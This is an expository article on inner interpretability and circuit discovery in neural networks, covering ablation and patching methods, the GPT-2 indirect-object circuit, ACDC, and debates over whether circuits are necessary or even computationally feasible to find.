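# Inner interpretability and whether neural networks can be understood through circuit discovery

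## What inner interpretability is and how circuits are found

Inner interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function gives good outputs on example data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody writes the resulting computation, and a person can learn very little about it by reading the weights one by one. Much of the work on this problem is now called mechanistic interpretability. A common method is circuit discovery, in which researchers pick one behaviour and search for the small part of the network, the circuit, that produces it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, say that many applications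 of neural networks depend on whether this search is feasible.

### A network as a graph

Circuit researchers treat a network as a computational graph. Each node is an operation, and an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ means that $v$ takes the output of $u$ as one of its inputs. A node's activation is the number or vector it outputs on a particular input. A circuit is a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and some of the edges on the paths between them.

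The researcher chooses whether the graph's nodes are single neurons, whole layers or something in between. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the usual nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token's position. An attention head copies information from one position to another, and an MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly, and the graph needs an edge for each such pair. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 edges in it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

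Inner explanations differ from the more familiar input attribution methods, which score the features of an input. Suppose a model reads a sentence in which the name John appears twice, and then predicts a different name. An input attribution method might show that the second "John" strongly influenced the prediction. That may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain the processing between input and output. An inner explanation has to identify the components that detected the repetition and the ones that used that information.

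### Where the terms come from

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses "inner interpretability" for methods that explain a network's internal structures and representations, and excludes input attribution from its survey. It reviews over 300 works and sorts them by the part of the network studied: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Circuit analysis takes up one short subsection, under subnetworks, so the field is much wider than circuits. At the time, Räuker and colleagues judged that many of the successes of circuit analysis concerned toy models and had required intensive effort from human experts.

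Interest in network internals is much older than the terms "inner interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it from 1980s work on how networks spread concepts across many units through the 2014 visualisations in which early layers of an image classifier responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. "Mechanistic interpretability" became the common label later, as separate vision and language research communities converged.

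"Circuit" in the present sense comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The paper makes three claims, all of which it labels speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activation space, often single neurons, that respond to something a person can name. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The most detailed example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. The weights that feed a curve detector from simpler detectors in the previous layer are themselves arranged along a curve. They are positive where a simpler detector of matching orientation should fire and negative for opposing orientations. To check this reading, the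 team set all the weights by hand to follow it and got neurons that closely mimicked the originals.

When researchers applied the idea of a circuit to language models, the nodes became attention heads and other ready-made components instead of features. Every node in the 2020 kind of circuit came with a meaning, but the later kind is a list of parts whose meanings researchers have to find through further experiments.

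Both versions assume that language models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls the circuit hypothesis. Training does not guarantee this. A network could in principle spread each capability over nearly all of its parts, and a search for small circuits would then return either most of the network or something misleading.

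Circuit discovery is a bottom-up approach in which researchers first locate the components that matter and then try to explain what they compute. In a top-down approach, they start with an algorithm the network might be running or a concept it might represent, and look for a match in the activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the top-down approach requires knowing in advance what to look for. The bottom-up approach can identify a subgraph without revealing what it does, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) proposes a framework for building and refining the higher-level explanation.

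### Ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies indirect object identification (IOI), an example that much later work has used as a test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one, was 3.56.

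This work dates from 2022, when GPT-2 small was already tiny by the standards of the time, but researchers still return to the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to audit the same model and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The difference from 99.3% is probably due to scoring. Wang and colleagues count every case where "Mary" ranks above "John", while the later figure seems to count only cases where the right name is the model's first choice among all tokens.

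To test whether a head matters for the task, a researcher ablates it by removing its contribution, then measures how the logit difference changes. Downstream components still take the head's output as input, so the researcher has to substitute another value, usually one of three kinds.

Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant.

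Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average output over a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues computed this average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar and the fact that the head outputs some name, but loses information about which name it is and whether a name was repeated.

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from a single other input. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method because they argue that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce. The other input must be chosen carefully. For a task where the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, Shi and colleagues describe swapping 1973 for 1901. This removes only the constraint on the answer and keeps the sentence's form and topic.

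Activation patching uses the same operation for a slightly different purpose. Researchers copy a component's activation from the run on one input into the run on another and check whether the output changes to match the first input. If an activation copied from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name makes the model answer "John", that activation carries information about which name is repeated. Researchers use the term loosely, and both Shi and Conmy apply it to every substitution, including replacement with zeros. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes to separate its direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads.

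### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A person could do the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the attention heads of GPT-2 small do roughly this. They found the circuit by working backwards from the output.

Three heads in the late layers had the largest positive direct effect on the answer. At the final position, these *name mover heads* attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average attention probability of 0.59) and copy what they attend to. To test the copying, the team computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the *negative name movers*, attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the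 name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge against heavily penalised mistakes.

Path patching into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, revealed four *S-inhibition heads* that lead the name movers to select "Mary" over "John". (S stands for the subject, here John.) These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and write a signal that reduces the name movers' attention to both occurrences of the name. The signal encodes the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and position has the larger effect.

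That positional information arrives by two routes. *Duplicate token heads*, acting at the second "John", attend back to the first one. *Induction heads* also act at the second "John" but attend to the token just after the first, where *previous token heads* have recorded the preceding name. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns; in this circuit, their output indicates a position. To check this, Wang and colleagues patched altered positions into the output of the duplicate token and induction heads. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in different names at unchanged positions produced less than 8% of that fall.

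When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight strongest of these *backup name mover heads*, four closely resemble ordinary name movers, and the rest behave differently from them when nothing is knocked out. Wang and colleagues guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Whatever its cause, the redundancy is a problem for the whole method, because ablation is supposed to reveal what a component does, and here it changed which components did the copying.

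The complete circuit has 26 heads in these seven classes. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of the network, counting pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 18% of the 144 heads. The explanation also omits the MLP layers, which the team left running throughout. Knocking out all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

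Wang and colleagues checked the circuit against three criteria that later researchers have also used, with variations. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output, measured here by the size of $|F(M) - F(C)|$. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reaches 87% of full performance. Shi and colleagues define faithfulness more generally as the average, over the task's data, of any chosen measure of how far the two outputs differ.

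Faithfulness alone is easy to satisfy in a misleading way. Imagine a model with two identical subcircuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ running side by side, where either is enough to give the answer. $C_1$ alone would be perfectly faithful, and an explanation that mentioned only $C_1$ would be wrong about the model. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

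$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, so that circuit and model remain alike under the same damage. In the imaginary case, removing $C_1$ from both leaves an empty circuit on one side and a working model on the other.

Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of the 26 heads on the full dataset, so they tested a sample. Random subsets gave small differences, and so did removing whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit failed this test, the hardest they used.

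Minimality means that every part of the circuit contributes to its performance. For each node $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other nodes such that removing $v$ noticeably changes performance once $K$ is gone. Every head in the circuit met this criterion, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. A theorist would use "minimal circuit" more strictly, to mean that no smaller part of the circuit is sufficient by itself. The union of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is minimal by Wang's criterion, since each half matters once the other is gone, but not by the stricter definition, because $C_1$ is sufficient by itself.

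The criteria can also conflict, so a researcher who ranks circuits by faithfulness alone may choose an incomplete one. As a baseline, the team built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction: if the model works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The result supports the circuit, although they concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without it.

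### Automating the search: ACDC

All of this took a lot of manual patching. Conmy and colleagues observed that several teams had followed the same routine. Each team chose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decided how finely to divide the network into graph nodes, and then patched repeatedly to remove the parts that did not matter. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the last step.

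ACDC takes a graph $G$, a set of task inputs, a matching set of corrupted inputs that do not elicit the behaviour, and a threshold $\tau$. It starts with a subgraph $H$ equal to $G$. To evaluate $H$, it runs the model on a task input while every edge outside $H$ carries its activation from the corrupted input. It then compares the predictions with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. ACDC works backwards from the output node towards the input and tries deleting each incoming edge in turn. It removes the edge permanently if the deletion raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, and otherwise keeps it.

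Take an invented graph with an input $I$, two heads $A$ and $B$, an output $O$ and four connections: $I \to A$, $I \to B$, $A \to O$ and $B \to O$. Set $\tau = 0.1$. A run might go like this:

| Connection tested | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B \to O$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | delete |
| $A \to O$ | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | keep |
| $I \to B$ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | delete |
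| $I \to A$ | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | keep |

The third row follows automatically because $B$ no longer has any route to the output. ACDC returns the circuit $I \to A \to O$, whose predictions differ from the full model's by 0.03.

But these numbers could come from a network where $B$ has almost nothing to do with the task or from one where $B$ is a backup that could have done the job as well as $A$. If $B$ is a backup, testing $A \to O$ first might have raised the divergence by only 0.04. ACDC would then have deleted $A \to O$, kept $B \to O$, and returned $I \to B \to O$. Neither order would show that both paths can do the task. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order of testing changed the result, and the backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that this situation is not unusual. The threshold also limits only the increase in divergence from each deletion,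 not the total, so fifty deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.09 would all pass and add up to 4.5.

On the task of continuing a sentence with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. On IOI, every head in the recovered circuit that Conmy and colleagues display belongs to Wang's circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, a stronger claim than the original paper makes. ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers and recovered them only at very small thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted inputs. For two tiny transformers built to run a known program, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched with zeros but did poorly when it patched with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge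 that the "correct" circuits used for scoring came from human researchers, who had probably included some needless edges and missed some important ones.

### Replacing interventions with gradients

ACDC measures the effect of each edge separately, which takes about 32,000 measurements over the dataset for GPT-2 small. The number grows steeply with the size of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together using a linear approximation, which predicts how much a function will change by multiplying the change in its input by its slope.

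Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to the edges of the graph. Let $a_u$ be the activation of node $u$ on the task input, $a_u'$ its activation on the corrupted input, and $L$ the metric. The estimated effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(a_u' - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial (\text{input of } v)},$$

with the slope taken on the task input. One run of the model on each input supplies the activations, and one backward pass, the routine that computes gradients during training, supplies every slope at once. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones. The cost in runs of the model no longer depends on how many edges there are.

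However, the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of patching. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the task input and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching it would lower the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge as irrelevant. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. At activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the slopes are 1, 0 and 0. Their average of one third, times the change of −3, gives −1, the correct effect. The extra points require extra passes, and the result is only an estimate, so checking a circuit from either method still requires ablating everything outside it.

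### Neurons with several meanings

A circuit whose nodes are neurons is readable only if each neuron represents one thing, and many represent several. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They also found a layer with a clean car detector, followed by a layer that spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition. Their explanation is that a layer has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store extra features with little interference as long as those features rarely occur together.

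Many researchers have therefore switched to using learned features as the nodes of the graph. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Yin and colleagues report that each feature tends to respond to a single recognisable concept, such as sport or a particular grammatical structure, which makes circuits easier to read. The autoencoder reproduces the original activations only approximately, so a circuit of learned features describes a slightly different network from the one under study. The graph is also much bigger. If each layer has ten times as many features as neurons, there are a hundred times as many possible connections between two layers, and testing each one by intervention soon takes too much computation.

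## The argument that science and society depend on circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work even in a small model. People who think the effort worthwhile usually point to what they could do with the results, such as making AI systems safer or learning how the brain handles language. In the opening lines of their 2025 paper, Adolfi and colleagues make a stronger claim: many proposed applications "hinge on" the feasibility of inner interpretability through circuit discovery. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to rest on four premises:

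1. Important uses of neural networks require people to predict, control or explain what the networks do.
2. Prediction, control and explanation require knowledge of the mechanisms inside a network, because observing its behaviour is not enough.
3. Those mechanisms lie in small circuits.
4. People can find the circuits with realistic amounts of time and computing power.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the dependence claim, that the important uses are possible only if researchers can find circuits. Premise 4 is that they can. If premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 4 is false, those uses are impossible. But if premise 2 or 3 is false, people may be able to do the same things without circuits, and the difficulty of finding circuits matters much less.

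Adolfi and colleagues examine only premise 4. They list the uses in their first paragraph, turn immediately to the need for efficient procedures, and spend the rest of the paper analyzing how hard various searches are. For premise 3 they cite the circuit hypothesis, which they present as something that might be true. They call mechanistic understanding contentious and adopt a working definition, under which a good result is a short description that also lets people predict or control the network in some limited sense. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that their proofs that many of these searches are intractable can't show, without the other premises, that any particular use is impossible.

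### Only circuits, or circuits among other things

The claim that science and society depend on circuit discovery could mean that circuit discovery is necessary or, more weakly, that it is one useful approach. The abstract of the 2025 paper comes close to the stronger claim. The introduction repeats the abstract's sentence without the words "via circuit discovery", then describes circuit discovery as complementary to the top-down approach. If the two approaches are complementary, the failure of one need not end the project.

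The strong reading is interesting only if the circuits are small, and whether they are is an empirical question. A broader definition of "circuit" could save the strong reading. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the entire network is a trivial sufficient circuit, so every behaviour has a circuit if size doesn't matter, but finding that one takes no work and teaches us nothing.

Researchers can also control a model without finding a circuit. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers "steer" a language model by adding a vector to its activations. Given the word "good", the model produces "bad" if they add a vector for "antonym" and "bueno" if they add one for "Spanish". The same vectors work in many contexts. Someone who uses one has learned something about the inside of the model, which is consistent with premise 2, but they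 don't need to know which components compute the antonym. Serre and Pavlick treat circuits and these distributed patterns as two levels at which researchers can study a network. This view fits the weak reading but is hard to reconcile with the strong one.

### What each use requires

The uses listed in the 2025 paper differ a lot in which premises they need. Pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it cheaper to run, needs the fewest. An engineer wants a smaller network that gives the same outputs, and nobody has to understand it, so premise 2 is irrelevant. In the imaginary model with two identical subcircuits, an engineer could delete one and still meet that goal. Pruning doesn't need the circuits to be very small either. Removing 40% of a network saves money even if the remaining 60% is hard to interpret.

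Editing means changing one behaviour while leaving the others alone. An engineer needs some knowledge of the network's internals to decide what to change, but a circuit may not be the best target. Adolfi and colleagues list steering and editing among the possible uses of a *patched circuit*, a set of neurons that drives a behaviour when researchers patch it. They also cite researchers who question whether locating a behaviour helps with editing it. A circuit would probably be most useful for foreseeing side effects, such as when the heads behind an unwanted behaviour also serve useful ones.

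Ensuring that a network is safe requires predicting its behavior on inputs that nobody has tried. A circuit is local if it matches the full network on a known set of inputs, and global if it matches on every possible input. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences from a few templates, so it is local. Assurance about a deployed system requires a global circuit, or at least a good reason to expect a local one to match the network on other inputs. The safety argument therefore depends on premise 4 in its most demanding form.

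Models of the brain and of language aim to explain, so for them premise 2 is close to true by definition. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Serre and Pavlick give the example of Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices across hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than classical cognitive models did. But critics found that it sometimes predicts well without any information about the task, by exploiting regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide. The example is slightly awkward for premise 2 because withholding the task information is itself a behavioural test. Well-designed behavioural tests can rule out a mechanism, although it is much harder for them to establish one.

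This use also depends on a fifth premise, that the network's mechanism resembles the brain's. Studying the network alone cannot show this. Serre and Pavlick accept this, but they think that even a mechanism that differs from the brain's can suggest hypotheses for neuroscientists to test.

Extracting domain insights means learning about the world from a network that outperforms people at a task, which requires that people can understand what the network knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The worry is that a network may rely on "alien concepts"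 that no one can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research can't succeed without some version of the principle, but they acknowledge that they offer no argument for its truth. Premise 3 doesn't provide one either, because a circuit of six neurons could be easy to find even if nobody could make sense of any of the six.

### Whether safety requires looking inside

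Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend premise 2 in the case of safety. They start from Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Under the 2024 text they cite, the people who oversee a high-risk system should understand its capacities and limitations, look out for unexpected behaviour and be able to intervene. Testing before deployment helps, but there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a system can pass every test and then fail on a new input.

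Kästner and Crook don't think the usual explanation methods fill the gap. LIME, for instance, approximates a classifier with a simple linear model to show which features mattered for one decision. Even many such explanations together don't explain how the system works as a whole. They conclude that researchers should work out a network's functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together, much as biologists study an organism.

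Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Identifying the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why the model relies on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

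The example only partly supports premise 2. Ordinary reliability tests would probably have missed the problem, but anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found it without looking inside the network. Knowledge of the network's internals provided a reason to try that test and an idea of which others to try, which is valuable but not a guarantee. The example does not support premise 3, because the finding concerned individual neurons and not a circuit. Kästner and Crook use "mechanism" broadly, for any organised structure that does a job in the network. They note that some researchers equate mechanistic interpretability with the study of circuits, and so present the study of distributed representations as an alternative to it. Kästner and Crook count both as part of the same enterprise.

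The argument requires an understanding of whole systems, but its main case study is the InceptionV1 curve detector, which spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The case study is presented as a proof of principle, and it is a good one, since the researchers rebuilt the circuit by hand. Going from there to an account of a whole system is a big extrapolation.

Maya Krishnan takes the opposite side in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenging the widespread view that machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so an engineer asked for interpretability doesn't know what to build. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other aims, which they can often meet without it. Suppose a company worries that its model for screening job applications discriminates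 against women. It can compare the model's decisions for men and women with similar qualifications, look for skewed training data, and retrain the model. If the disparity goes away, the company has achieved its aim without finding out how the model represents anything.

Grote makes a related argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He says opacity matters because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was developed on and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. As alternatives to explaining a model after the fact, he considers relying on evidence that it is reliable or building an interpretable model from the start. A hospital that did either would not need circuit discovery.

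The best reply open to Kästner and Crook is that a track record only covers inputs like those already in it. The screening model may treat men and women alike on last year's applications and differently on next year's, and a statistical audit gives no reason to expect one or the other. Someone who knew what the model responds to would be in a better position to tell. Kästner and Crook also don't claim that everyone needs this knowledge. They accept that getting it takes a lot of resources and may only be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

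But a defender of Krishnan can reasonably reply that researchers also check circuits on a finite set of inputs. If a circuit matches the model on 100,000 sentences, the evidence that it will match on a very different sentence is still a track record. To improve on testing, researchers need some reason to think the circuit generalises, such as a proof or an understanding of what each part computes. A list of components with a high faithfulness score provides neither. So premise 2 looks plausible for safety in high-stakes cases, but satisfying it requires much more inner knowledge than circuit discovery usually provides.

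People also deploy networks inside larger systems, which complicates explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic explanations apply to the model, which outputs a probability for each possible next token. The system around it may sample many answers, use tools or combine several models. When the rest of the system is complex, an explanation of the model may leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

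### Three hopes in cognitive science

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines why people in psychology, linguistics and neuroscience expect so much from network internals. It describes three hopes and calls them folklore because their proponents had not checked them against what computer scientists know about computationally hard problems.

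One hope rests on researchers' complete access to artificial networks. They can read every activation, switch off any unit and repeat an experiment exactly, which no one can do with a brain. The 2024 paper quotes Grace Lindsay and David Bau, who write that this access makes experiments on networks easier and quicker than experiments on real brains. It also quotes Lindsay's later claim that causes are much easier to prove in a network. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, had already stressed this access, but for a more cautious purpose. She argued that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analysis tools work, and that they should try the tools on artificial networks to find out. Her proposal leaves open whether the tools would pass, and even what "understanding" a network should mean, so "folklore" seems a bit harsh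 for it.

Complete access to a network makes each experiment easy to run, but there can still be too many to run. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need roughly $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Nobody searches exhaustively at that scale. ACDC makes one measurement per edge, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best circuit. Whether a better method could be both fast and reliable is a mathematical question that access to every neuron doesn't settle.

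Another hope is that interpretability will scale up to large networks doing realistic tasks. Lindsay and Bau, in another passage that Adolfi and colleagues quote, see the ability to handle the complexity of real-world stimuli and behaviour as a benefit of artificial networks. Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability techniques should scale to large models, which is more a requirement than a prediction. They add that researchers often test the techniques on small networks and simple tasks. These quotations are weak evidence that the methods will scale, though they are good evidence that people want them to.

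Kästner and Crook offer reasons for optimism. Researchers don't have to inspect the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because they can look for patterns, and the same pattern can recur many times in one network. Findings may also carry over from one model to the next. Kästner and Crook base this claim on the *contravariance principle* of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, which implies that systems able to perform a complex task efficiently should converge on similar functional organisation. If that is right, studying one language model would make its successors easier to study. The principle would also support drawing conclusions about brains from networks. However, it concerns what systems compute, and doesn't guarantee that the computation happens in a small part of the network or brain.

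The last of the three hopes is that trained networks contain insights that nobody put there. The 2024 paper quotes Lindsay on discovering mechanisms that researchers did not build in, and Räuker and colleagues on gaining domain insights by thoroughly interpreting high-performing systems. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi put forward the boldest version, which started a long argument.

### Whether a trained network contains a theory

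The argument is about Noam Chomsky's linguistics. His followers hold that children hear too little language to learn its grammar from scratch and must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, replies that language models learn grammar from predicting text, without the innate principles this tradition considered necessary. He also claims that the models are themselves scientific theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's.

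To explain how a network could be a theory, he imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, $1/r$, or with distance squared, $1/r^2$. The physicist writes one equation that covers both:

$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

and looks for the value of $\alpha$ that best fits the measurements. If it comes out near 1, the force weakens with distance. If it comes out near 0, the force weakens with distance squared. Fitting the parameter is a way of choosing between theories. Piantadosi then writes the equation in a less helpful form:

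$$F(r, \alpha) = \frac{\alpha \cdot (r - 1) + 1}{\log\left((e^r)^r\right)}$$

The denominator is $r^2$ and the numerator is $\alpha r + (1 - \alpha)$, so this is the same equation, but a reader would have to work out which value of $\alpha$ stands for which law. He argues that a language model is like this, but with billions of parameters. Training searches a huge space of possible theories, and the result is hard to read "even though the theory is certainly in there".

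Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, responded to an earlier manuscript of Piantadosi's paper. They argue that the idea of a theory hidden in a black box is a category error. In the gravity example, the physicist starts with two hypotheses from classical mechanics and uses the fitting procedure to pick one, so the procedure is a tool for testing a theory. With a language model, as Piantadosi says, nobody wrote down hypotheses beforehand, so there are none to test by fitting the parameters.

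Kodner and colleagues suggest a different comparison, with the three-body problem in physics. Physicists have no general closed-form solution for the motion of three bodies that attract one another, and neural networks have shown promise at predicting it, but no one concludes that the network should replace the theory of gravity. Kodner and colleagues also bring up Ptolemy, whose Earth-centred system of circles upon circles at first fitted the observed motions of the planets better than Copernicus's system did. They ask whether astronomers would ever have found the true theory if they had believed it was somewhere inside Ptolemy's model.

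Piantadosi's second equation is a good answer to the charge of a category error. The two equations are algebraically identical, so if the first expresses a theory, the second does too, and only the notation hides it. Kodner and colleagues can reply that $\alpha$ means something in both versions only because a person designed the equation around two known laws. That seems right about the example, but it doesn't rule out training producing a structure that deserves to be called a theory. It does mean that someone has to find the structure before claiming it is there.

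The word "certainly" is harder to defend. Serre and Pavlick report a study of models trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits very accurately but failed to generalise to related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws, even though the laws were simple and had generated all of the training data. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a network contains the right theory, and a search for the corresponding circuit might find a collection of shortcuts instead.

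Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects the claim that large language models are better theories than those of generative linguistics. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, partly supports Piantadosi. His reasons concern the state of Chomskyan linguistics, particularly the evidence against the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone. They don't help settle whether there is a readable theory inside the network.

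Neither side of this exchange relies on the strong reading of the dependence claim. Piantadosi thinks that language models have already taught linguists something without anyone tracing a circuit. In his view, the models show that a learner can discover hierarchical structure in language without having it built in, and comparisons between types of network show which assumptions help. Kodner and colleagues dispute such inferences, because a network may succeed at a task in a completely different way than a person does. But they also think that linguistics can do without network internals. They call research on internals a step in the right direction for understanding the models, but argue that even someone who could probe a language model perfectly would understand a prediction machine without having explained human language.

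### Explanations that people can use

Piantadosi's two equations give identical predictions, but a physicist would much prefer the first. Adolfi and colleagues draw on an account of explanations as objects that people can query efficiently, which makes sense of this preference. They connect it with a remark by Cao and Yamins that models are a way of making an explanation tractable. A reader can quickly see from the first equation what $\alpha = 0$ would mean, but has to work to get the same answer from the second. Similarly, a full list of a network's weights is a perfectly accurate description, but hardly anyone can use it to answer questions except by running the network and seeing what comes out. A small circuit might let people answer questions such as which heads to switch off to stop a behaviour.

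This is probably the best argument for wanting circuits specifically, because it gives a reason to care about their size. Adolfi and colleagues (2024) go further and infer that extracting the insights from a network should also be feasible with real-world resources. That inference conflates the resources needed to find an explanation with those needed to use it. A circuit that takes a year to find could take seconds to consult. A linguist who wants to know how a model handles relative clauses might accept a year's wait, since the answer would still be interesting, but a company that replaces its model every few months could not.

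## Mathematical proofs that finding circuits is computationally hard

Whether people can find circuits in a realistic amount of time is partly a mathematical question. Timing today's methods can't settle it, because somebody might invent a faster one. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can rule out fast methods, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Adolfi and colleagues use it to show that for many versions of circuit discovery, no method can be both fast and correct on every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

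### Earlier results on brains and on inputs

Some of the earlier work was about brains. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) imagine a researcher who has access to a neural network, a stimulus, a behaviour and a systematic way of running experiments, and who wants to know which circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. They prove that this task is intrinsically complex even without the obstacles people often assume are the main ones, namely incomplete wiring maps and limits on what experimenters can observe or disturb.

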